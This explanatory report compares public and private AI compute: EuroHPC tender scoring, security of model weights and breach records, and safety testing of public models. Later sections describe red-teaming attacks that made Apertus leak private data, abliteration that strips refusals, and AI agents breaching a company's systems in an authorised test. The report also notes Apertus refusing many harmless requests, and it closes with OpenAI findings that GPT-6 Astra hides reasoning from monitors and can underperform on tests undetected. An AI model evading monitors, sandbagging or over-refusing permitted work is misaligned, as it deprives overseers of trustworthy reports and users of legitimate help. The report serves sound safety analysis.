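Evaluators score the bids in two stages. Technical quality makes up 40% of the first-stage score, impact 20% and financial feasibility 40%. Security falls mainly under "quality of service", which is worth at most 15 of the 100 technical points, or 6% of the first-stage score. "EU added value", which covers strategic autonomy and European technology, is worth up to 60 of the 100 impact points, or 12% of the first-stage score.

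The first stage counts for half of the final ranking, so these shares fall to 3% and 6%. The number of chips and the range of services together count for a quarter, and price counts for the last quarter.

| What evaluators mark | Maximum points | Share of first stage | Share of final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of service, including security and trustworthiness | 15 of 100 technical | 6% | 3% |
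| Sustainability and energy efficiency | 10 of 100 technical | 4% | 2% |
| EU added value and strategic autonomy | 60 of 100 impact | 12% | 6% |
| Hosted models, guardrails and audit tools | 25 of 100 for scale and services | – | 6.25% |
| Number of chips | 50 of 100 for scale and services | – | 12.5% |
| Price | 100 of 100 for price | – | 25% |

These percentages are only a rough guide to how much security counts, because the 15 points for service quality also cover user support and protection from foreign laws, and some aspects of security also appear under other criteria. A bid that scores fewer than 9 of those 15 points is rejected, however low its price.

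A bidder has little incentive to go above that pass mark. Going from 9 points to a perfect 15 adds 6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 points to the final score. A bidder for a large gigafactory could gain as much by promising 24,000 more H100-equivalents in the second phase, about as many as JUPITER has. It would lose about as many points by charging 5% more than the cheapest rival. Since a single mark covers both help desks and security, a bidder could also make up for mediocre security with an excellent help desk.

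### What the tender asks about models

EuroHPC JU awards some marks for safety tools. For the most advanced level of service, evaluators look for "advanced AI guardrails", which are filters that block harmful requests or outputs, along with "safety compliance tools" and ways to audit systems against the AI Act. These share 25 points with hosted models and several other services, with none reserved for safety. The marks are for offering the tools, and a customer training its own model would be free to ignore them.

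Neither the minimum requirements nor the award criteria cover who will test models trained at a gigafactory for dangerous abilities, or what happens if a test finds them. Any such duties would belong in the model framework contract, which every bidder must accept. The outline of that contract in the June slides covers foreign access, changes of ownership, the location of data and the handling of chips, but not testing models or halting a training run. The slides were preliminary and did not list every clause, so the contract may contain more.

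Energy use is graded much more precisely. Evaluators grade a site's energy efficiency by the ratio of its total electricity use to the electricity its computers use, and a ratio of 1.10 or less counts as excellent. They also grade water use and renewable power against set thresholds. EuroHPC JU could have written a similar scale for safety, for example by giving marks to sites that report every very large training run to a public testing body.

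There is a reasonable case for leaving testing out of the conditions. Developers know their models better than a site operator does, and the AI Act already places duties on them. A second set of tests might also push customers towards sites that don't require it. But the sites will be large enough that some oversight by the operator would be useful. At 40% of top speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days, four times as much as JUPITER. The operator would see a job of that size even if it knew nothing about the model.

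The public buyers will have most influence over the computing hours they buy. They may ask a consortium for a single block of capacity for an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large general-purpose model, and the consortium must try to provide it. Since the buyers choose the project, they could require independent tests before granting the time, without changing the terms for anyone else on the site.

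The evaluators may not notice the gap. The technical expertise requested in the June slides covers large AI facilities, chips, AI methods and benchmarking, but not dangerous capabilities.

### When the state has the machine or the site

The public sector has a stronger position in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition the European Commission launched in February 2026. European developers compete for time on EuroHPC supercomputers to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. Because the public sector owns the machines and is giving away scarce computing time, it can attach conditions to the prize without asking a private owner to impose them on other customers.

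A model of that size could need a large share of a public machine. If all 400 billion parameters were active and the developer trained on 10 trillion tokens, the run would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of what JUPITER could do in ninety days. Because EuroHPC JU owns the machine, it could release the computing time in stages and require tests between them. The tests would have to come before publication, because the model is meant to be open.

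The US Energy Department divided the roles differently when it announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory in October 2025, in partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Solstice would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000. A Blackwell chip performs a little over twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Solstice alone would be more than twice the minimum size of a large gigafactory.

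The department described Solstice as a new kind of public-private partnership, which industry would help pay for and government scientists would use for research. In its announcement, the department did not specify who would own the chips, how the partners would divide the time, or which safety rules would apply to commercial users. Reuters reported that in a parallel deal with the chipmaker AMD at Oak Ridge, the department would host machines that companies paid for, and both sides would share the computing power.

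In such a deal the government contributes the site, the electricity supply and a laboratory that already vets its users. That could give it more practical control than EuroHPC JU will have over a gigafactory, because laboratory staff can guard the building and may run the network. But physical control does not determine what a company may train during its share of the computing time. If the contract leaves that decision to the company, a machine inside a national laboratory could run commercial jobs under the company's rules.

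The department can already pass conditions down a chain of contracts. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), under which a contractor runs the physics laboratory near Chicago, contains a clause for projects under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for AI in science. A laboratory that wins an award must include the clause's requirements in its agreements with every partner that receives part of the money. The clause begins with data rights and applies only to one funding call, but the department could use the same method to require safety tests. EuroHPC JU could use it to extend screening duties to a hyperscaler's customers.

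### Conditions that come with the chips

A government can set conditions on a cluster without paying for any of it. The Gulf states' new clusters depend on American chips, which need an export licence from the US Commerce Department. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. Each purchase would provide roughly as much computing power as a full-sized gigafactory.

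The department made its approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". American officials have worried mainly that chips sold to the Gulf could end up in China, or that Chinese companies could use them remotely. These conditions therefore deal with security and screening users, not with testing models.

Even so, the United States probably has more power over these clusters than EuroHPC JU will have over a gigafactory, because the Gulf companies cannot buy comparable chips in large numbers elsewhere without losing American goodwill. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This power weakens once the chips arrive, although buyers will want more chips and can face heavy penalties for breaking a licence. It also depends on what Washington wants, and a future administration might relax the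 conditions in exchange for something unrelated to AI.

Europe is partly in the same position. All eleven chips in EuroHPC JU's table of performance scores come from American companies. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Under the contract terms in the June slides, a gigafactory with American processors would have to comply with any US restrictions on their use. EuroHPC JU wants the sites to be free of unauthorised foreign interference, but it has had to make an exception for these restrictions.

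### When a minority buyer can set the terms

A buyer's bargaining power depends more on what the owner would lose without the deal than on the buyer's share of the cost. The gigafactory payments are purchases, and EuroHPC JU expects "exceptional volume discounts" on them, so a consortium gains much less than the sum it receives. Suppose a large site gets €400 million of public money over five years, or €80 million a year, makes a 10% profit on it, and can borrow €2 billion at an interest rate one percentage point lower because the income is guaranteed. The deal would then be worth about €28 million a year to the owner, with €8 million from profit and €20 million from lower interest.

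With these invented but plausible figures, the owner would accept a condition that cost €5 million a year, such as recording large training runs and paying outside experts to inspect them, but would refuse one that drove away a hyperscaler paying €300 million a year. A minority buyer can therefore probably get security standards, logs, inspections and notice of very large jobs. It is much less likely to get the right to halt another customer's training run, unless other sites impose the same rule or a law requires it.

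A buyer can get more before it awards the contract, while several bidders are competing and it can reject any that will not accept its terms. Afterwards, EU procurement law prevents substantial changes without a new competition, so the buyer needs to have reserved the right to add conditions. If the next EU budget funds the expansion of the sites, EuroHPC JU will have a second chance to use its money to obtain conditions, since four-fifths of the planned EU contribution comes then. It would still be working within the framework contract it signed at the start.

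National governments have limited freedom to set safety conditions on the sites they help pay for. EU law restricts the subsidies that a government can direct to companies of its choice, and member states have no role in selecting the winners so that they avoid those rules. EuroHPC JU warned them that even limiting their support to single-country projects could look like control over who gets the money. A government that offered to pay only for a site with strict model testing might run into the same objection, so such a condition would have to come from EuroHPC JU and apply to every bidder. EuroHPC JU can no longer add one for the three largest sites without reopening the competition. It could still change the tender for the other four before February, but this would probably cause another delay.

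## Security of machines and model weights

Governments built most of the public machines that now train AI models so that thousands of outside scientists could log in from their own universities. Their operators therefore have to accept security risks that a weapons laboratory would not. As a result, a state may be worse at stopping the theft of a model from these machines than its experience of guarding secrets on computers since the early nuclear weapons programmes would suggest.

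### Open-science supercomputers

Most users of an open-science machine do not work for the organisation that runs it. Once they have an allocation, they log in over the internet, often from abroad. The operator confirms who they are and where they work, and usually asks for a second proof of identity at login. Operators do not usually investigate users' backgrounds, except that the American laboratories vet foreign users.

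NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), guidance from the US standards body, divides a supercomputer into four zones. Users log in through the access zone, the only one with a direct connection to outside networks. Their jobs run in the computing zone and their files stay in the storage zone. Administrators manage the system from the management zone, which ordinary users should not be able to enter.

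The storage zone is probably the most important one for a model in training. Training software regularly saves a full copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not waste the whole run. On a shared machine, these copies sit in the same storage system as other teams' data. NIST notes that file permissions and operating system controls are often the only barriers between users. Depending on the configuration, someone with administrator rights on one node may have them across the whole machine.

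Users also take turns on the same chips, and data from one job can remain in a chip's memory when the next begins. NIST recommends resetting the chips between jobs, but they can't be used for research while they reset. Many other security measures on these machines also reduce performance. Scanning a petabyte of files for malicious software can slow everyone's work, and a conventional firewall can slow large transfers of data. According to NIST, most supercomputers devote their resources to performance rather than security tools, and users may value security only as long as it doesn't slow them down much.

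Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) turned this general advice into a more specific "overlay", which adapts 60 of NIST's standard security controls to supercomputers. The team of seventeen includes staff from Argonne and the three American weapons laboratories. The overlay builds on NIST's "moderate" baseline. NIST also has a "high" baseline for systems whose compromise could do severe or catastrophic harm, and the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would arguably need that level of protection.

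NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) also acknowledged that a machine supporting several separate tenants might need its own overlay. Many research clouds fit that description. The draft advised operators to keep the most detailed logs in the management zone and the next most detailed in the access zone. This is a sensible use of limited resources because a rogue administrator can do the most damage, but it leaves less detailed logs in the zones that hold the weights.

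Federal agencies must apply NIST's baselines to their own systems, including those that contractors run, and an official must authorise each system before it operates. Inspectors general can audit these systems. However, NIST describes its 2024 guidance as "a conceptual guide, not a checklist", so an auditor could not fail a site on that document alone. Arrangements vary more in Europe because each hosting entity answers to national authorities as well as to EuroHPC JU.

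After a breach, the operator typically closes the machine to users, replaces everyone's login credentials and looks for altered software. Scientists lose days or weeks of work, and the public usually finds out because so many people can't log in.

### Classified machines

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons. It ranked as the world's fastest in November 2024, but few scientists can use it. Users need a security clearance, which involves an investigation of their past jobs, finances and foreign contacts. They must also show that they need the particular information. A physicist cleared to work on one weapon has no automatic right to read about another.

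Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet. Staff leave their phones outside, and moving a file to a less secret system requires a formal review. The laboratory uses separate machines or networks for work at different levels of secrecy, rather than relying only on file permissions. An Energy Department assessment office outside the weapons programme's management inspects the laboratories and tests their defences. Someone who mishandles secrets can lose their clearance, and with it their career, or go to prison.

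This system has had serious failures too. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, copied weapons simulation codes from the secure part of the laboratory's network to the open part, and from there onto portable tapes. The laboratory did not discover the copying until 1999. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts. They never charged him with passing anything to a foreign government. The case closely parallels the theft of model weights, since Lee had a clearance and the codes were files he could copy.

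In 2004, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped nearly all work there after staff could not find two classified disks, and some activities did not resume for months. Investigators eventually concluded that the inventory was wrong and the disks had never existed. Few companies racing to release models would stop work for that long over a missing disk.

A private model can also run on a classified public machine. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. The government therefore guards that copy, but other copies remain on commercial clusters, and a thief could target whichever copy is easiest to steal.

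### Company clusters

A frontier developer gives fewer outsiders access to its training clusters than a public centre does, but it still has to trust many people. Its researchers need to work with the models, and employees of the cloud company may maintain the hardware. Most go through ordinary employment checks rather than government clearance, which many could not get because they are foreign citizens.

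In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still stored model weights outside the data centre, on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. She expected this to become less common.

Some developers have added stronger controls. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than a hundred security measures, including a requirement that two people approve certain kinds of access and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The speed limit works because weights are large. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy it in about thirteen minutes. A cap of ten megabytes per second would stretch that to about 22 hours, which gives a security team time to notice.

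A public centre would struggle to cap outbound data, since its users legitimately move enormous amounts of scientific data every day. A developer can set a cap because it seldom has a good reason to send the weights anywhere. The cap is less useful for small models, because a specialised biological model with seven billion parameters would take up only 14 gigabytes, and a thief could copy it out in under half an hour.

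Companies mostly hire their own auditors to check whether they follow a commercial standard such as ISO 27001. Passing the audit shows that a company manages security in an organised way, but not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Companies also have more freedom than a public centre to keep a breach quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. The New York Times reported in 2024 that executives had told staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government and had taken no customer data.

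### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five classes of attacker and a security level (SL) for each. A system reaches a level if it could probably defeat that class of attacker and all the weaker ones. Most security standards instead list measures to take.

| Level | Attackers the system should probably defeat | Rough resources for one operation |
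|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

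The gaps between levels are large. SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, but a state that treats a model as one target among hundreds will give up much sooner than one that has made it a national priority. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. They thought defending against the most capable states would take years of investment.

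No official body publishes security ratings of the companies. The FAR.AI speaker said of her own estimate that the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) assumed that a leading American developer would be at about SL2. Anthropic's announced aim in 2025 was roughly SL3 with gaps, because it did not cover attacks by some sophisticated insiders or by states that specifically targeted the company. That aim does not establish how secure the company was, and both it and the *AI 2027* assumption may now be out of date.

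Public AI clusters do not seem to have published ratings either. Judging by how they work, a shared research machine would have trouble reaching SL3, since thousands of outside users already have a login and a few administrators can access everyone's files. A classified network is much closer to SL4 but still might not reach SL5, which requires defending against operations that a rival state would spend years preparing.

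The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* attempts to set out requirements for the top level, and its first revision notes that frontier developers need standards suited to fast-changing, productive data centres. Contributors to the RAND report have proposed a national "sprint" to reach SL5, in a proposal published by the think tank IFP. If it succeeded, the measures would probably be useful on private clusters as well as public ones.

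Even perfect protection for the weights would not protect what the staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, and identifies 44 ways of losing them. Insights are harder to contain than weights, which a developer can put on a few guarded machines, because they may appear in code, in a message or on a screen that a visitor sees. A public programme that requires open publication deliberately discloses many of its insights. To guard them, a programme would need to restrict what its scientists could publish and discuss, which would be a much bigger change than improving physical security.

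### The record of breaches

In May 2020 intruders broke into supercomputers in several European countries. Britain's national machine, ARCHER in Edinburgh, closed to users for more than a week, and German centres including Jülich and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich also shut off access. Swiss and Spanish centres reported problems too. Scientists often have accounts at several centres, which let the intruders move between them with stolen logins. Security teams found evidence that some of the intruders had used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The known damage was mainly lost computing time, when researchers wanted the machines for COVID-19 research. The intruders could probably also have read research files.

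A more alarming case may have happened in China, where in February 2026 an account called FlamingChina offered to sell more than ten petabytes of data that it said came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* (Yee, 2026), a CNN report, says the state-run centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. Samples of the data appeared to contain documents marked "secret" and weapons simulations. Several experts thought the samples looked genuine, and Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne said they were what he would expect from such a centre. CNN could not verify where the data came from.

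PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) quoted a doubter, the malware archivist Vx-underground, who had never heard of the group and estimated that storing ten petabytes would cost about $43,000 a month. NetAskari, the blogger who first examined the samples, could not confirm the total. Chinese officials had not commented by April. Someone probably obtained real files from the centre, but the claimed volume is unproven.

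The seller said the extraction took about six months. Ten petabytes over six months averages roughly 640 megabytes per second, fast enough to copy the 800-gigabyte model in about 21 minutes. Even if the seller exaggerated a hundredfold, the copy would take about 35 hours. A centre that can lose data for months without noticing would be unlikely to catch the theft of a model in time.

Japan's state-funded Fugaku, once the fastest supercomputer in the world, had a suspected breach in November 2026. Haslam (2026), in *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*, reported that the intruders had installed unauthorised software and might have taken the personal data of more than 4,000 users. RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, took it offline. Udinmwen (2026), in *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer*, reported that the intruders had stolen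 the credentials of over 4,500 users and that RIKEN still did not know what had left its network.

In the best-documented recent intrusion at a frontier developer, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to test Anthropic's systems under the company's programme for outside testers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that, through other firms' business software, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that the agents had not reached the weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

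Cathedral presented the incident as a warning about national security. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating and of not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Some details support Anthropic's view that its core defences held. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the Washington Post, Cathedral tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before it turned to outside suppliers. Anthropic's monitors also flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

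But the Slack messages matter because RAND's later report counts internal communications among the places where valuable insights leak. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. Public laboratories also buy ordinary business software, so they have a similar weakness.

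The number of these cases is a poor basis for ranking public and private security, because a public centre has to explain why thousands of scientists can't log in, whereas OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed out of the news for more than a year. The intruders also reached different things. In the public cases they got into the computing systems themselves or, in Tianjin, apparently took clients' files. Cathedral got into offices rather than the training cluster, and neither side reported any theft of weights. This weakly suggests that the companies guard weights better, but a successful theft by a state might never come to light.

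### What the Genesis Mission requires

The United States is trying to combine open science and national security on one system. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an executive order of 24 November 2025, requires the Energy Department to build an American Science and Security Platform. The platform will link the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure commercial clouds, federal scientific data and AI models, and it must support large-scale training.

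The order sets three main security duties for the Secretary of Energy:

- The platform must meet requirements suited to its national security mission, including rules on classified information, supply chains and federal cybersecurity.
- Outside collaborators must follow "uniform and stringent" rules for access to data, models and computing, and comply with privacy and export-control law.
- The Secretary must establish procedures to ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators.

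The department will presumably vet people according to what they can reach on the platform, which makes the barriers between its parts more important than the order's wording about vetting. The order calls for the highest standard of vetting, which, read literally, would mean a full clearance for everyone. But it also provides for fellows, interns and apprentices to use the platform, and the Secretary has to report each year on the participation of student researchers. Investigating every student as thoroughly as a warhead designer would be impractical.

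The order does not name a RAND level or say how to protect the weights of a model trained on the platform. The Secretary's annual report must cover six subjects, including research results and partnerships, but not breaches or security tests. The department could report those under "operational status" or send them to Congress separately. LawAI, a research institute, argues in its commentary on the order that the mission is also an opportunity to modernise oversight of research with dangerous applications, which better network security would not provide.

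In *Genesis Catalyst* (2025), the law firm Mayer Brown expected demanding compliance rules but doubted that the order's deadlines were realistic. Funding is another constraint. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more money. NIST's account of how supercomputing centres usually spend their resources suggests that the department will choose chips over security staff if it can't fund both.

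Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil's larger aim is an "Internet of Science". Linking laboratories lets a scientist in one place use data and instruments in another. It can also let an intruder move between them, as the European centres found in 2020, unless each laboratory runs its own checks on every user from the others. But a single platform could also give the least secure laboratory the same monitoring as the most secure.

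Some of the mission's models may not need secrecy. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) describes a plan to develop models whose weights anyone can download. The main security danger for these models is tampering, since an intruder who secretly altered one before its release could affect everyone who used it. The developers would need to control who could change the training data and weights, and keep a record that let others confirm the published copy was authentic.

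### Whether skill at secrecy carries over

A classified machine is secure largely because it has few users and few connections. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each account on a machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 200 accounts is stolen is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 4,500 accounts, roughly the number in the Fugaku case, it is about 99%. A stolen login does not by itself expose a model, but the operator of a widely shared machine has to assume that some accounts have already been stolen and build the machine's internal barriers accordingly.

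The state's record outside its most secret networks is also poor. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (August 2026) reported break-ins at important institutions. Their ordinary government networks have many users and connections, and in that respect are more like a shared research cluster than like El Capitan.

Some of the weapons laboratories' skills transfer. They know how to investigate staff, detect spies and design buildings that are hard to bug, and NIST drew on their specialists for its overlay. A government could use those skills on a public frontier cluster by limiting it to a few hundred vetted users and a separate network. Outside scientists would work on other machines or send questions to the finished model without receiving its weights. Such a cluster would be much safer from theft, but it would no longer be the open resource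 that most public compute programmes promise. It would also lose many of the foreign researchers AI development depends on. The sovereignty terms in Europe's gigafactory tender leave this choice open, because a site can bar foreign governments from ownership and still give thousands of Europeans a login.

A government can guard a cluster in this way without owning it. American defence companies have handled classified work in their own buildings for decades, with security-cleared staff and government inspectors. A state could require the same of a frontier developer as a condition of a contract or licence, and its intelligence agencies could warn the company about particular threats. Public ownership would mainly make it easier to keep paying for such measures when they slowed the work.

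## Research culture and the testing of models

Developers do most of the safety testing of their own models, and they usually focus on work that earns them credit from an employer or funder. Scientists at universities and public laboratories build careers on papers and on code and data that others use. Companies sell access to their models, so they have good reason to keep the weights and methods secret.

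### Open release and controlled release

Public funders often make openness a condition of computing time, as NAIRR does. *Public AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, asks governments to go further and support models that are "permanently open" and as close as possible to the frontier. Its seven principles include open release and conditions on the use of compute, but none concerns dangerous capabilities.

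Openness lets outsiders find problems quickly. A Swiss public consortium released Apertus 1.5, a pair of language models, in October 2026. By November, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) had shown that the models protected private data poorly, which would matter to a hospital planning to use them. The experiment gave each model invented records of three people and told it to disclose a person's data only to that person. The larger model leaked someone else's data 4% of the time when a user asked for it directly, but 95% of the time when the user gave a wrong social security number or diagnosis and asked the model to correct it.

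Otroshi Shahreza could also run this test on company models because Google, Meta and Alibaba publish some of their weights, so the test didn't depend on public ownership of the cluster. The trick never worked on Google's largest Gemma model, but it worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B 87% of the time. The Swiss team went further than those companies by publishing a copy of the model from each stage of its later training. This allowed Otroshi Shahreza to compare the stages, and the later ones were not consistently safer.

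The drawback of open release is that nobody can undo it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed its first open-weight model in several years. AINews quoted the company's explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can fix a fault for every user at once.

A developer that controls release also controls what outsiders learn. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a document describing its safety tests until about three weeks later. Until then, users had to take the company's word that the model was safe, whereas with open weights they could at least have run their own tests.

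### Models trained on public machines

BLOOM was the first very large language model trained on a public cluster. *BLOOM* (BigScience, 2022) describes 3.5 months of training on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. Hundreds of researchers contributed. They tested the model mainly for social bias and published no red-teaming for weapons or cyberattacks, which was normal in 2022. Their main protection against misuse was a "responsible AI" licence. It banned a list of harmful uses and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same bans, but the researchers could not check whether users complied.

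The Apertus models come from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs the Alps supercomputer. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano et al., 2025) puts the training compute of the first 70-billion-parameter version at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of what JUPITER could do in ninety days. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes training that version on another two trillion tokens, which added about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb for training compute.

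Two European examples were trained on MareNostrum 5, the EuroHPC machine in Barcelona. EuroLLM-22B, from a group of universities and companies, covers all the EU's official languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the smaller Salamandra models itself. The table gives the main facts about each model. Training compute is estimated with the same rule of thumb for every model except the first Apertus.

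| Model and machine | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Licence | Safety tests its developers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022), Jean Zay | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | Responsible AI licence with banned uses | Mainly social bias |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026), Alps | 70 billion | 7.6 × 10^24, including the first version | Apache 2.0, with a use policy at download | Bias, toxicity, jailbreaks, hazardous knowledge, manual tests, outside testers |
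| EuroLLM-22B (2026), MareNostrum 5 | 22.6 billion | 5.4 × 10^23 | Apache 2.0 | None among its listed benchmarks |
| Salamandra-7B (2025), MareNostrum 5 | 7.8 billion | 6.0 × 10^23 | Apache 2.0 | Bias and general safety |

Apache 2.0 is a common software licence that allows almost any use. Anyone who downloads Apertus from its official page must first accept an acceptable-use policy, but the licence lets them share copies with people who may never see that policy. BLOOM's licence was stricter on paper than its successors' licences.

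American laboratory machines mostly train models for science, and chatbot safety tests, such as checking whether a model refuses to write a threatening letter, make little sense for these. *AERIS* (2025) describes a weather and climate model with up to 80 billion parameters that Argonne trained on Aurora. In performance tests, the machine sustained about 10^19 operations per second, fast enough to do all of EuroLLM-22B's training in less than a day. In 2022, an Argonne-led team trained a biological model, GenSLM, on the genomes of bacteria and coronaviruses to spot dangerous new variants. Unlike a weather model, GenSLM would need a safety test that checks whether it could also help someone design such a variant, and few people are qualified to judge the result.

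### How thoroughly the public teams tested

The Apertus team's testing is the most thorough of the four. Xu and colleagues argue that anybody can train an open model to stop refusing, so testers need to measure what it could do without its refusals. For each candidate release, they made an "abliterated" copy, suppressing the internal pattern that makes the model refuse, and gave outside testers access to it. They also tested by hand whether they could get help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. A single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release.

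OpenAI used a tougher version of this idea on its open-weight model before releasing it in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, rather than only removing the refusals, on the assumption that a determined attacker would do the same. Abliteration adds no knowledge to a model, so OpenAI's method gives a better estimate of what an attacker could eventually build, but it costs more and needs staff who can recognise a dangerous answer.

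In manual tests of the first version, the Swiss team found nothing it thought would justify a delay, and it also released the second version. The team has withheld its detailed criteria because they could help an attacker, but it offers a report of the manual review on request. Even a project that publishes its data, code and values therefore keeps some of its safety work confidential, as companies do.

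Standard benchmarks allow a rough comparison with company models. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, some plain and some using jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. The score is the percentage of requests that succeed, so lower is better. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran a version of it on many open models:

| Model | Who trained it | Successful harmful requests |
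|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B (preview) | Public machine | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Company | 12.0% |
| Salamandra-7B | Public machine | 14.5% |
| Apertus 70B (first version) | Public machine | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Company | 38.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Company | 49.4% |

The differences within each group are larger than any difference between the groups. The scores also don't track how much testing the developers published. EuroLLM-22B did best here, yet *EuroLLM-22B* (Ramos et al., 2026) lists benchmarks only for following instructions, general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and translation. One likely explanation for the result is that the developers took many training answers from other developers' models, including company models that had already learned to refuse. A low score can also mean that a model is too weak to give a useful answer.

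The second version of Apertus improved slightly, to 29.1% for the larger model, but became less useful. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, its refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6% over the last stages of training. Some of those requests do deserve a refusal, so the rate of mistaken refusals is lower, but many users would still find the model annoying. The smaller model complied with only 1.3% of plain harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those disguised by human-written jailbreaks.

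Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is the models' limited ability, not their training to behave well. That is a reasonable defence for a model well behind the frontier, but public programmes aim to catch up with the best company models, and a downloadable model that did so would lose that protection. Other people can also keep training a published model, so its abilities can grow after release.

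### What a frontier company tests

A leading company publishes much more about safety. Its system card describes a model's tests, results and remaining risks. Its frontier safety framework is a standing policy that links dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and conditions for stopping. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its highest level of danger is "Critical".

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach that level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the system card, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of everything the model does internally. It also added an alignment test, which checks whether the model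 behaves as its developers intend. The model must pass this test before staff may use it.

OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on its staff's work. The model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Internal and external testers also tried to jailbreak it, and the company checked that tricks found in earlier rounds no longer worked.

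The summary also includes unflattering results. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI published these findings, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment as Otroshi Shahreza could test Apertus, and they cannot know which results OpenAI left out.

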